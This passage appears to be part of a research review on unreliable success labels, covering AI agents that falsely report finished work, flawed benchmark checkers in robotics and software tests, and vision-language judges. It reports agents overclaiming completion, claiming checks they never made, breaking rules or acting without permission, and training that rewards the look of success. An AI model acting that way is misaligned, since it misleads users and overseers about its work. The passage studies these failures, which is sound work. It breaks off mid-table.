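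The overstated claims of success were of three kinds. In 110, the agent said all of the work was complete when part was missing. In 71, it said the software handled a condition it didn't handle, and in 56 it treated an intermediate result as proof of the final one. In many cases the agent had done real work. One agent merged the changes for a developer's proposed update, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong copy of the project, so the proposal was unchanged. Another reported that a fix was live and healthy because the previous version had passed a health check. Someone who saw that the tests had passed, but didn't check what they covered, would have accepted both reports.

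### What the developers measure

AI companies publish system cards, which describe how new models performed in the companies' own tests. The 2026 cards cover false claims in ways that are hard to compare with one another or with the studies above.

Smyth and colleagues note that the card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the model's misaligned behaviours in coding work. Forkast describes an example from the card in which the model edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation when it had not. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI estimated the rates of misaligned behaviours from its employees' real coding tasks, and that the highest rate for any behaviour was 0.251% of tasks.

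That is about 150 times lower than the 37.2% that Yang and colleagues found in coding reports, probably because the two rates count different things. OpenAI counts conduct that it considers misaligned, while Yang and colleagues count any claim the record doesn't support, including a miscount. OpenAI's figures are more useful for comparing its own models. GPT-5.6 had higher rates of misaligned behaviour than earlier releases, and the OpenAI card reports that it was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. It is unclear whether overclaiming also increased.

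Smyth and colleagues also report that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims". Digital Applied (2026) cites a related test from the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in which 4.6% of Fable's summaries of its coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, however, Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review 39 times out of 100, so a low rate for code summaries evidently doesn't mean a low rate for long file reviews.

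The same card examines 886 internal sessions with Mythos 5. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) reports that in these sessions the model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. These problems recurred, but the descriptions don't give a rate.

Other honesty results in system cards concern different behaviour. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, but the pressure came from instructions to say something false. An agent that reports unfinished work as done usually has no such instruction.

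### Why do agents make false claims?

One explanation is that agents misread the feedback they receive, or that the feedback itself is wrong. The forged confirmations are the best evidence, because Yin and colleagues changed the feedback but kept the task the same. Some forged responses contained a clue that the agent missed. On the stock-trading site, one response gave an order's status as "pending", but Gemini 3.1 Pro reported that it had sold all the shares. Agents can misread genuine feedback too. In one of the coding cases, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line confirming that the check had run, and reported "All clean".

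Misreading can't account for the false claims in OverclaimBench. Those agents received no message saying they had read a file they never opened, and their own records listed the files they had opened. Misreading is also hard to square with some of AppWorld's false successes, which tend to follow a long series of calls that only read data. If an agent never tried to place an order, for example, it had no confirmation to misread.

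A second explanation is that agents don't check the result before they report it. This fits the internal sessions with Mythos 5 and the browser runs, where reloading the page would have exposed the forgery. It also fits the robot agents in RUIBench, where Codex rarely looked at the scene again before a false claim, and the low telecom rate, because someone else checks the result in those tasks.

Agents can fail to check their work even when told to. The text-reading browser agents all had a rule in their prompt telling them to verify the task before sending the final message, and they still had the failure rates given above. More reasoning doesn't necessarily help. Advani found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which had the highest rate in customer service, wrote long passages about why the action should have worked before falsely claiming success, without looking up whether it had.

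An agent can also claim to have checked work without really checking it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof containing an error and asked it to approve the proof. When it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form and reported that it had checked the argument line by line. Smyth and colleagues suggest, but do not claim to have established, that the model recognised a familiar proof and reproduced it from memory.

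The third explanation is that training rewards the appearance of success. If the person or model grading an answer sees only the final report, a confident claim of completion may score higher than an admission that ten files are still unread, so training would favour the claim. This could happen even with a careful grader. If the training tasks were short enough that agents always finished them, learning to report the work as done would have earned the same reward as learning to do it, and the difference would appear only on longer tasks.

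Smyth and colleagues set out both versions but tested neither, and the supporting evidence they cite comes from other work. OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts which looked successful, and it responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the admission of failure. In OverclaimBench, 93.6% of the incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading, which suggests that the remedy was too narrow but doesn't show what caused the remaining cases. Yang and colleagues point to a more direct example, in which a model trained to imitate the output of software tools learned to add assurances of success. These raised its scores from a judge model without making its predictions more accurate. The mechanism can therefore occur, but that model was simulating an environment, not reporting on its own work.

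False claims should become more common as tasks get harder if agents make them mainly to avoid effort. Smyth and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that cheating is concentrated in its hardest tasks. In Advani's AppWorld data, however, the share of failures that agents reported as successes fell from 88.2% on the easiest tasks to 70.1% on the hardest. On easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made 23 calls on average, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure, so they seem to have stopped early without noticing that anything was wrong. The two findings may not conflict, because cheating and mistakenly believing a task succeeded are different behaviours.

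Recent training on long agent tasks with automatic rewards may have made the problem of false success claims worse or changed its form, but it probably didn't create it. The AppWorld models date from 2023 and 2024, before companies put much more effort into this kind of training, and they already claimed success in three quarters of the failures where they gave a status. Older training methods could have contributed, because people who rate chatbot answers can also prefer confident ones.

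## Can a benchmark's own checker serve as the ground truth?

Most of the error rates in the last two sections depend on a checker. For example, agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline episodes, but the benchmark's code decided which episodes had failed, so any mistakes in that code affect the 45% figure. Audits from 2025 and 2026 found flaws in most of the benchmarks they examined. Where checkers' wrong labels have been counted, they are usually rarer than agents' false claims. Repaired checkers changed 3% to 6% of the labels on RoboTwin 2.0, while false claims made up 20% to 25% of all episodes in RUIBench.

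### How a checker reaches its verdict

A checker for a simulated robot measures something about the scene, such as the distance between two objects, and tests whether it meets a fixed condition. In the robot benchmarks discussed here, the checker runs repeatedly during the episode. The episode counts as a success if

$$C(s_t) = 1 \text{ for some } t \le T$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the simulator at step $t$, $C$ is the checker's test and $T$ is the time limit. The benchmark stops the episode at the first step that passes. The label can therefore be wrong because the checker measures the wrong thing, tests the wrong conditions or decides too early.

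Developers often test a checker on expert demonstrations. RoboTwin 2.0, for example, uses a starting scene only if a scripted expert passes the checker in that scene. This confirms that the checker accepts one correct way of doing the task, but not that it accepts others. Because the expert doesn't fail, the test also can't show that the checker rejects failures, and a checker that returned "success" for every episode would pass.

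### How SimAudit searches for wrong verdicts

In November 2026, Song and colleagues published SimAudit, an automated method for finding states that a checker gets wrong. One case comes from a RoboTwin task in which the robot has to place an object, here a computer mouse, on a stand.

A language model first reads the instruction and writes down what has to be true for the task to count as done. It then writes a separate description of what the checker accepts, based only on the code. This separation makes the code less likely to influence how the model interprets the task. In this case, the checker requires the mouse to be within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and both gripper commands to be "open". It doesn't test the mouse's height or whether it touches the stand.

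The model next generates up to four states in which the checker's result should differ from a person's judgment. In one proposed state for the stand, the robot holds the mouse above the stand and never sets it down. In another, the robot pushes the stand along with the mouse.

To test a proposal, the model writes a short program that creates the state in the unmodified simulator, using the robot's own motions where possible. The program for the mouse made the robot grasp it, carry it over the stand, lift it and send the command to open the gripper. On the next physics step, the checker returned success while the mouse was still in the gripper, 21 cm above the stand.

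Finally, SimAudit runs the program again with several cameras, and a separate vision-language model reviews the images. The model receives the instruction and the checker's verdict, but not the code. It accepts a case only if the images clearly show that the verdict is wrong and that the state could really occur, which excludes cases such as a bottle that floats because the program put it in mid-air.

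Song and colleagues ran SimAudit on 142 tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 (a set of simulated kitchen tasks) and RoboDojo. The model proposed 568 states, and the checker returned the predicted verdict in 183 of them. After the review and removal of duplicates, 61 defects remained, of which 40 produce false successes and 21 produce false failures. They affect 49 tasks, about a third of those audited.

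The reviewer rejected 59 of the 91 RoboTwin cases that reached review: 37 as physically unrealistic, 19 because the images contradicted the claim or showed a reasonable success, and 3 because the images didn't show the state. The whole process cost an average of $0.78 in model fees and took 18 minutes per task, so a benchmark's developers could easily afford to run it before release.

### Five causes of wrong verdicts

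Song and colleagues assign each defect one main cause.

| Cause | Example | False successes | False failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | A "shake bottle" task passes when the robot lifts the bottle 3 cm without shaking it | 17 | 0 |
| Unstated requirement | A figure 8 fails after a half turn, although it looks the same | 0 | 15 |
| Indirect signal | The mouse counts as placed once the gripper receives the command to open | 10 | 6 |
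| Loose geometry | A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as being in the cup | 10 | 0 |
| Temporary success | A stack of three blocks passes just before it topples | 3 | 0 |

Only indirect signals cause both false successes and false failures. Nearly all of these defects occur because the checker reads the command sent to the gripper instead of the actual state of its fingers, as in the earlier examples of the cup on its coaster and the mouse above its mat.

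The direction of the errors also depends on the benchmark. In RoboCasa365, 17 of the 18 defects produce false successes. Many come from code shared across tasks that tests only contact and horizontal distance, so fruit lying beside an overturned colander counts as being in it. In RoboDojo, 9 of the 12 defects produce false failures, all because the checker enforces requirements that the instruction doesn't state. RoboTwin has 20 defects of one kind and 11 of the other. No single correction, such as lowering every simulated success rate by a few points, would work across benchmarks.

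### How many labels the repairs change

A defect matters only if policies reach the state that exposes it. To measure how often this happens, Song and colleagues repaired the checkers and scored the same episodes with the old and new versions. The repaired checkers use contact forces to decide whether the gripper is holding something, test the conditions in the instruction, and count a success only if the conditions hold for one second. They still accepted 1,233 expert episodes, which is some evidence that the repairs didn't make the checkers too strict.

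On RoboTwin 2.0, repairing the checkers reversed 10.2% of the successes and 1.6% of the failures for π0.5, a policy from Physical Intelligence. In 1,000 episodes, the original checkers would label 462 as successes and 538 as failures. The repaired checkers would change about 47 of those successes to failures and about 9 of those failures to successes. This changes 5.6% of all labels, but the success rate falls by only 3.9 points, from 46.2% to 42.3%, because the errors partly cancel.

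If the repaired checkers are right, the original ones have a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.92 for this policy. Their balanced accuracy is 0.95, much better than the 0.59 and 0.65 for the agents' claims in RUIBench. But their specificity is worse for stronger policies. The last column below is calculated from the published percentages.

| Policy | Original success rate | Repaired success rate | Labels changed | Share of failures originally labelled success |
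|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA 2.0 | 93.9% | 90.8% | 3.3% | 35% |
| LingBot-VA | 93.1% | 90.0% | 3.1% | 31% |
| Evo-1 | 68.3% | 65.5% | 5.2% | 11% |
| X-VLA | 64.9% | 61.6% | 4.7% | 10% |
| π0.5 | 46.2% | 42.3% | 5.6% | 8% |

The original checkers wrongly mark about 3% to 5% of each policy's episodes as successes, but the two best policies fail so rarely that these errors make up about a third of their failures. LingBot-VA's figure is rough because it is based on only eight false successes. An auditor who used the original checkers as the reference for LingBot-VLA 2.0 would miss about one failure in three, even though the checkers label about 97% of its episodes correctly.

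The repairs didn't change the ranking of the policies on any of the three benchmarks, but success rates on single tasks changed far more than the averages. In the clearest case, the bell-pressing task described earlier, X-VLA fell from 95% to 20% and π0.5 lost all its successes. In a task where the robot places a stapler on a mat, Evo-1 had no successes under the original checker, which required an exact angle that the instruction doesn't mention. Under the repaired checker, it succeeded in most episodes. An average over 50 tasks can hide such errors, but a dataset for training a robot to press bells or place staplers would contain many wrong labels if the original checkers labeled it.

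The results for the other two benchmarks cover only tasks with a known defect, so they overstate the effect on each benchmark as a whole. The largest change was on RoboDojo, where the success rate of a policy called VPP rose from 30.0% to 39.1%, a difference of ten episodes out of 110.

The re-scoring is more lenient than the search for defects in one respect. It lets each episode continue after the original checker returns success, so the percentages leave out early verdicts that later proved correct.

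### What the audit could have missed

Two people independently examined all 61 defects and confirmed every one. They could see the checker's verdict, which may have made agreement more likely, but the cases are meant to be obvious from the images. They also examined 50 randomly chosen cases that the reviewer had rejected and found no real defects. At 95% confidence, up to about 6% of the rejected cases could still be real defects, or around seven in total.

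It is less clear how many defects SimAudit missed. The 568 proposals are exactly four for each of the 142 tasks, so the model reached its limit every time and might have found more if the limit were higher. The repaired checkers still contain any defects SimAudit missed, so the true share of wrong labels could be higher than the 3% to 6% that changed.

Wan and colleagues describe three ways to validate a method of scoring robots: compare its verdicts with human labels, measure how well a policy trained on it performs, or search for cases that it scores wrongly. SimAudit searches for wrongly scored cases, which helps find defects but gives a poor estimate of how common errors are, because the cases are not a sample of ordinary episodes. In the kitchen benchmark in *PROVE*, the built-in checks rejected 37% of successes, so errors can be much more common than the RoboTwin results suggest.

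### Errors in the prompt, the scene and the replay

A manual audit found problems that a perfect checker wouldn't solve. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind VIGIL, describe it in *Faster and Better?*. They became suspicious because some methods that speed up a robot policy by approximating its computations also raised its success rate on some tasks, though approximation shouldn't make a policy better. The researchers plotted the recorded movements against the region that each checker accepts, and watched the video where something looked wrong. They then looked for similar problems in seven benchmarks, including LIBERO and two of its variants.

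They found 22 bugs. Nine are conflicts between the instruction, the checker and the demonstrations, six give the policy the wrong prompt or starting scene, and seven prevent others from reproducing the conditions. They also list four design limitations, such as a simulated hammer that weighs 1 gram.

In one LIBERO-PRO task, the prompt came from an old filename and said to turn on the stove, but the checker required the stove to be off. Correcting such prompts raised the original policy's success rate on one group of tasks from 0.4% to 53.2%. In a RoboCasa task, the robot had to move drinkware between two counters, but the software sometimes assigned the same counter as both source and destination. Those episodes met the success condition before the robot moved. Excluding them lowered π0.5's success rate from 20% to 0%.

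Another RoboCasa bug could mislead an auditor who re-scores stored episodes. When a saved success is reloaded, the checker can wrongly report a failure, because the objects go back to their saved positions while the checker uses target positions from a newly generated scene.

When an instruction and a checker conflict, it isn't always obvious which one to change. RoboTwin's "place shoe" instruction says only to put the shoe on the mat, but the checker also requires the toe to point in a particular direction. The demonstrations follow the same rule, so arguably they define the task and a policy trained on them should learn it. Keeping the checker's rule is therefore reasonable for comparing policies trained on those demonstrations. It is harder to defend in a dataset that stores a label next to the instruction, because later users would see a shoe on a mat labelled as a failure. Chen and colleagues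 removed the toe requirement, but in a task about ordering blocks by size they kept the checker's rule and added it to the instruction.

Even a clearly stated criterion leaves a choice of threshold, and that choice can change which policy scores higher. In a scanning task, Chen and colleagues varied how far out of line with the object the scanner could be for an episode to count as a success. At a tolerance of 25 mm, the original policy succeeded in 31% of episodes and a faster version in 36%. At 50 mm, the original succeeded in 58% and the faster version in 50%.

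Unlike SimAudit's repairs, these did change rankings. In the shoe task, the original policy rose from 65% to 74% and overtook one faster version, which rose from 68% to 69%. The findings are compatible because Chen and colleagues compared versions of the same policy on single tasks, some chosen for their odd results, whereas SimAudit's rankings average over many tasks and mostly compare policies that are further apart. Many of the reversals could also be noise. The rates are whole-number percentages, so each task probably had about 100 episodes, which would give each rate a margin of error of about 9 points. On the LIBERO-PRO tasks with the wrong prompts, the original policy moved from last to first, but all four versions were within a point of each other before and after the correction.

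The two audits also found different flaws in the same tasks, which is another reason to doubt that either audit is complete. In one RoboTwin task, the robot has to pick up bottles and drop them into a bin. Song and colleagues found that the checker doesn't require the gripper to release the bottle. Chen and colleagues describe a robot that knocked a bottle off the table without grasping it. The bottle rolled into the accepted region, and the checker counted the attempt as a success.

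### Tests for software agents

Checkers for software agents can usually read the exact final state, but they have many of the same weaknesses. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) develops a checklist and applies it to ten popular benchmarks. In seven of them, a passing result didn't reliably mean the agent had completed the task.

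Many of these benchmarks compare the final state of a database or file system with an expected one. Zhu and colleagues recommend that such a comparison accept every correct final state, check for unwanted changes elsewhere, and use an expected state that an agent is unlikely to reach by accident. τ-bench, the customer-service test that preceded the tau2-bench Advani used, didn't meet the last condition. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, so the correct result is an unchanged database. An agent that did nothing passed all of these tasks and scored higher overall than an agent based on GPT-4o. An agent could also pass after falsely telling the customer that it had made the change.

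CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on websites, had a problem much like the one with RoboTwin's gripper command. In one type of attack, the agent has to make a database run the command "SLEEP". The checker only looked for that word in the log and didn't verify that the command had run, which inflated success rates by about 33 percentage points. OSWorld, a test of computer use, had false failures because changes to real websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks, which lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 points.

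Coding benchmarks usually run tests on the agent's code. In SWE-bench, an agent writes a patch (a set of code changes) to fix a reported bug, and it succeeds if the patch passes the tests that accompanied the original human fix. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write additional tests, ran them on both the human fix and the agents' patches, and reviewed the cases where the results differed. One bug involved fitting a curve to data with missing values. The original test covered only points missing both coordinates, and one agent's patch passed it but crashed when a point was missing only one.

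Yu and colleagues found that the original tests were too weak in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which professional developers had already screened. Agents had submitted 584 patches that passed these 26 tasks' tests, and 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong. This rate covers only the tasks with weak tests, so it isn't the error rate for the whole benchmark. Yu and colleagues also found errors in the program that reads the test results. Across SWE-bench Verified and a smaller version called Lite, they identified 345 wrong patches that had counted as successes. Correcting them changed the rank of 24% of the entries on the Verified leaderboard and 41% on the Lite leaderboard.

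OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which tests reject correct solutions. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular function name that the task never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. Yu and colleagues found false successes among patches that passed, and OpenAI mostly found causes of false failures among tasks that a model often failed, so neither sample could measure both errors.

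OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of its 731 tasks are broken. The automated review flagged 200 tasks and human engineers flagged 249. The engineers noticed overly weak tests more often, naming them as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the automated review.

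### Near-misses and the customer-service results

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested checkers more directly by giving them solutions already known to be right or wrong. For each customer-service task in tau2-bench, they removed one action from the reference solution or slightly changed one value to create a near-miss, which the checker should reject. They also added a harmless step, such as an extra database lookup, to create an equivalent solution that the checker should accept. They used related methods on five other benchmarks.

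| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Confirmed defects |
|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline and banking | 146 | 33 tasks accept a near-miss, and another 24 pass an agent that does nothing on the database comparison |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 tasks give full marks to a correct patch with one block of changes removed |
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 tasks accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one |
| MCP-Atlas, scored by a language model | 500 | 72 tasks get different verdicts on identical input, and 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
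| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 tasks accept a faulty result |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 39 | 3 tasks accept a faulty result |

These figures are shares of tasks, not of episodes, and a checker that accepts an incomplete patch produces a wrong label only when an agent submits one. But some checkers accept very bad solutions. For example, one task in Agents' Last Exam gives full marks to a program that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer".

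The tau2-bench results affect the airline figures in the previous section. On the 33 tasks that accept a near-miss, the checkers caught an average of only 53% of the near-misses. Some airline episodes counted as successes are therefore probably failures, and if the agent claimed success in them, Advani's method missed these false claims and its count is too low. The 45% could be too high or too low, because the missing episodes belong in both the numerator and the denominator. Zhang and colleagues didn't audit the retail or telecom tasks.

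None of the tau2-bench checkers rejected an equivalent solution, which is some evidence that the episodes labelled as failures did fail. But an extra lookup is a mild test, and a checker might still reject a valid solution that the task's author never considered.

### Correct results reached by breaking the rules

A checker that reads only the final state can't show how the agent reached it. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) used GPT-5 as a judge to check successful τ-bench episodes for six kinds of violation, such as breaking company policy, inventing a price or claiming to have taken an action it hadn't. They call a success with at least one violation a "corrupt success".

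| Model | Retail success rate | Without violations | Airline success rate | Without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

On the airline tasks, the share of successes that are corrupt ranges from 27% for GPT-5 to 78% for Mistral. On the retail tasks, Mistral ranks above Kimi by the checker's verdict but below it when corrupt successes are excluded. The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks and agreed with the judge on about 94% to 95% of them. They didn't do the same for the episodes the judge passed, so the number of violations it missed is unknown.

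If success is judged by the state of the database, most corrupt successes are not false successes. An agent can tell a customer the wrong refund policy and still leave the booking correct. The violations closest to a false completion claim are those in which the agent's statements don't match its actions. In the airline tasks, these made up 19% of GPT-5's violations, 15% of Mistral's and 2% of Kimi's. Anyone training an agent on these episodes might still want to remove all the corrupt ones, since the agent would learn to imitate the violations too.

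Cao and colleagues also found a few errors in τ-bench itself. Some tasks had a valid alternative solution that the database comparison rejected. In other cases, the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to carry out the action, and the episode could count as a success by accident.

The share of corrupt successes depends heavily on which rules count. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a similar analysis of tau2-bench, in which 48 of 58 perfectly scored episodes by Claude 3.5 Sonnet contained at least one violation. One common violation was messaging the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which breaks the benchmark's instructions but would rarely matter to the customer.

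The rules in *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on behalf of patients, are more serious. Agents achieved every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one rule in 254 of those (28%). In 164 runs they lacked a necessary permission, and in 126 they took an action or sent a message without the evidence for it. Claude Opus 5 achieved the required outcomes most often, in 81.6% of its runs, but broke a rule in 36% of those, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra. A dataset of runs selected only by outcome would therefore contain many in which the agent did something the patient hadn't authorised.

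## Can a vision or language model check the labels?

A vision or language model can catch many wrong labels, but its accuracy depends heavily on what the recording shows. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) tested four leading general-purpose models from late 2026. They reached a balanced accuracy of 92% to 93% on episodes from one type of low-cost robot arm, but 74% to 79% on episodes from other laboratories.

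To judge a robot's attempt, the model uses the instruction and a video or a few still frames. For a software agent, it uses the request and a transcript of messages and tool calls.

In an early version for robots, described in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) treated success detection as a question about a short clip, such as whether the robot had inserted a medium gear. They trained Flamingo, a vision-language model, on more than 100,000 human-annotated episodes of an arm inserting and removing gears. Its balanced accuracy on insertion was 94% to 96%, but most of the test episodes had also been in the training data. In a better test, with a change of camera, Flamingo still scored about 90% on insertion, while a conventional image classifier built for the same tasks fell from 98% or more to between 51% and 78%.

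Without this training, Flamingo did little better than chance on simulated household tasks and on videos of people. Newer judges usually get no training on the task at hand, so the question is how well they do on robots and scenes they weren't trained on.

### Accuracy across robots and tasks

*FailBench*, published in September 2026, contains 2,197 episodes from 14 public sources, 12 of them recorded on real robots. Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 models on it. Gemini 3 Flash, released in 2025, had the best average balanced accuracy at 0.77, or roughly one wrong verdict in four.

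The results behind the average differ widely between sources. In the table, RoboFAC and UR5-Fail are existing collections of robot failures, and REASSEMBLE contains recordings of people steering a robot arm through assembly work.

| Source | Episodes | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma-4-31B | Average of 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFAC, staged failures | 60 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| RoboReward, mixed tasks | 100 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
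| UR5-Fail, picking, placing and pushing | 139 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| ArmnetBench, low-cost arms | 300 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| RH20T, mixed tasks | 300 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| REASSEMBLE, assembly | 124 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

No model scored above 0.60 on assembly in this comparison. With 124 episodes, the 95% interval around 0.60 runs from about 0.51 to 0.69, so even the best model was barely better than guessing. In later runs with edited images, the best score on assembly was 0.65.

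Navasardyan and colleagues argue that judges do well when the outcome is visible in how an object moved, and badly when it depends on contact. This is plausible, since the difference between a seated peg and an unseated one may cover a few dozen pixels. But their evidence is informal, because they read a small share of the errors, mostly from one model, and did not classify the episodes by the kind of evidence needed to judge them.

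Wrong labels in the sources could also lower the scores, though not by enough to explain the assembly result. If 5% of the labels in each class were wrong, a perfect judge would still score 0.95. Eleven of the 13 models all disagreed with the label on the same 59 episodes, while the other two answered "failure" to almost everything. Those 59 episodes are a sensible place to look for labelling errors, or for outcomes that the cameras don't show.

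A model's good score on one data source is weak evidence of its accuracy on others. Navasardyan and colleagues cite WorldGym, which reported a balanced accuracy of 0.89 for GPT-4o on data from one family of robots and then used GPT-4o to judge generated videos. GPT-4o averages 0.69 across *FailBench*.

Agreement with people on overall success rates is even weaker evidence that individual labels are correct. AutoEval's comparison with human evaluation is an example of this kind of evidence. A judge that correctly labels 77% of successes and 77% of failures would report the right success rate for a policy that succeeds half the time, even though 23% of its labels would be wrong.

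### Which way do judges err?

Many judges label too many episodes as successes. Navasardyan and colleagues found that the reasoning of Gemma-4-31B, the best open model they tested, leaned towards "success". Its reasoning often mentioned a doubtful detail, but it still labelled the episode a success. In one episode, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl. The bowl was empty in every later frame, but the model's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside it. In another, grapes appeared to be between the gripper's fingers from one camera, while two other views showed them still on the table. The model had all three views and labelled the episode a success.

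Gemma's reasoning was longer when its answer was wrong (1,868 characters on average) than when it was right (1,464). Harder episodes may lead to longer reasoning, so this doesn't show that longer reasoning causes mistakes, but the errors can't be explained by too little reasoning.

*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) describes a similar problem in simulation. When the gripper touched nothing, some models classified the outcome as an attempted grasp in which the gripper had made contact with an object. Gemini 3.1 did so more than half the time. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 made errors in the other direction, classifying over half of one policy's successes as failed grasps. The models had to name the type of outcome, which is harder than choosing between success and failure, so their accuracy of at most 63% is not comparable with *FailBench* results.

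An auditor therefore can't assume that a judge's errors all inflate the success rate, and needs to measure both the false positive and false negative rates for the particular judge and data.

### How calling everything a failure scores 80%

Some published accuracies for judges are high because most of the test episodes have the same outcome. RoboFAC-7B, a model trained to detect robot failures, has a published accuracy of 80.6% on real-robot data. But 960 of the 1,204 episodes in that test are failures, so a program that always answered "failure" would be 79.7% accurate.

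*FailBench* has a balanced sample of 30 failures and 30 successes from the same source. RoboFAC-7B labelled all 30 failures correctly, but it also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. Its balanced accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{30}{30} + \frac{2}{30}\right) = 0.53$$

With the same behaviour on the original mix, its plain accuracy would be

$$\frac{960}{1204}\cdot\frac{30}{30} + \frac{244}{1204}\cdot\frac{2}{30} = 0.81$$

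which almost exactly matches the published figure. The model could hardly tell success from failure, and the 80% came from the mix. The test set for ViFailback, another failure detector, has the same weakness: 445 of its 500 episodes are failures, so answering "failure" every time scores 89%.

### Specialised training, cropping and voting

In *FailBench*, all five specialised detectors trained on robot failures scored below the general-purpose models they were built from. RoboReward-8B, for example, averaged 0.62 and its base model 0.68. Guardian had the smallest gap, at 0.627 against 0.629, but only because it did very well on two sources from its own developers' benchmark. On the other eleven sources, it scored 0.60 and its base model 0.64.

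Chen found the same pattern with RoboJev-27B, which he trained on about 52,600 robot episodes. On new recordings from the type of arm used in training, its balanced accuracy was 95.2%, compared with 88.1% for its base model. On episodes from other laboratories, it scored 78.2% and the base model scored 79.4%. Specialised training seems worthwhile for a team that will use the judge on its own robots, but not for auditing someone else's data.

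*Robometer* reports a better result for its specialised model, which had an F1 of 0.81 on 100 episodes from seven tasks, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward-4B and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini. The test detected failures from inconsistencies in frame-by-frame progress scores, which suits models trained to produce them. In Chen's test, Robometer ranked successes above failures fairly well on the other laboratories' episodes, but its balanced accuracy was only 59.8%, so the standard threshold of 0.5 was evidently wrong for those episodes. *Robometer* also found that RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot had moved the wrong object, a serious fault in a tool for checking labels.

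Cropping the image helps a little. Navasardyan and colleagues had one model look at four frames and draw a box around the area needed to judge the outcome, then gave a judge only that area. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, average balanced accuracy rose by 2.3 points. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. Balanced accuracy rose by nearly 11 points on one set of simulated episodes, probably because the important objects were small, but fell by more than 4 on PhAIL's bin-to-bin episodes. On assembly, it rose only from 0.57 to 0.59.

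Small gains on a single source mean little, because the same judge's results can vary from run to run. Gemini 3 Flash recognised 12 of the 30 REFLECT failures in the main comparison and 17 of the same 30 in the uncropped run of the cropping experiment.

Combining judges also helped little. A majority vote of the three best models scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one, and cost about three times as much. The vote scored 0.55 on assembly, since voting can't recover information that none of the judges can detect.

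### Robot judges from late 2026

Chen's test covers much newer models than *FailBench* does. The general-purpose models saw four frames from one camera. RoboJev and its base model, JEV-27B-VL, saw ten frames and, where available, the final image from other cameras. The table shows balanced accuracy.

| Judge | Low-cost arm, 268 episodes | Other laboratories, 459 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
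| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.5% | 74.4% |
| RoboJev-27B | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| JEV-27B-VL | 88.1% | 79.4% |

The low-cost-arm episodes come from ArmnetBench, where *FailBench*'s two best models scored 0.71 and 0.78. This suggests progress, but *FailBench* used only the most successful policy, while Chen's sample includes weaker ones, whose failures may be easier to spot.

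There is no clear progress on the other laboratories' episodes, which come from the *Robometer* team's evaluation data. The older Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.83 on *FailBench*'s sample of that data. The comparison is again loose, because *FailBench* removed ambiguous clips and supplied more of each video. Some of the apparent errors may also come from the labels, which are poorly documented.

How the judge is prompted can matter as much as which model is used. *PROVE* compared GPT-6.1 Sol with human labels on 6,500 simulated kitchen episodes. When asked directly whether the robot had succeeded, the model agreed with the human labels on 86.1% of episodes. Agreement rose to 96.9% when the model wrote the success conditions before seeing the outcome. In this method, the model drafts the conditions from the instruction, corrects them using pictures of the starting scene and the target object, and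 refines them using a generated picture of what the finished scene might look like. It then checks the conditions against 18 images from the last second of the episode.

The counts below follow from the published rates and show what each method would do to a training set.

| Source of the label | Failures accepted, of 2,738 | Successes rejected, of 3,762 | False successes among accepted episodes |
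|---|---|---|---|
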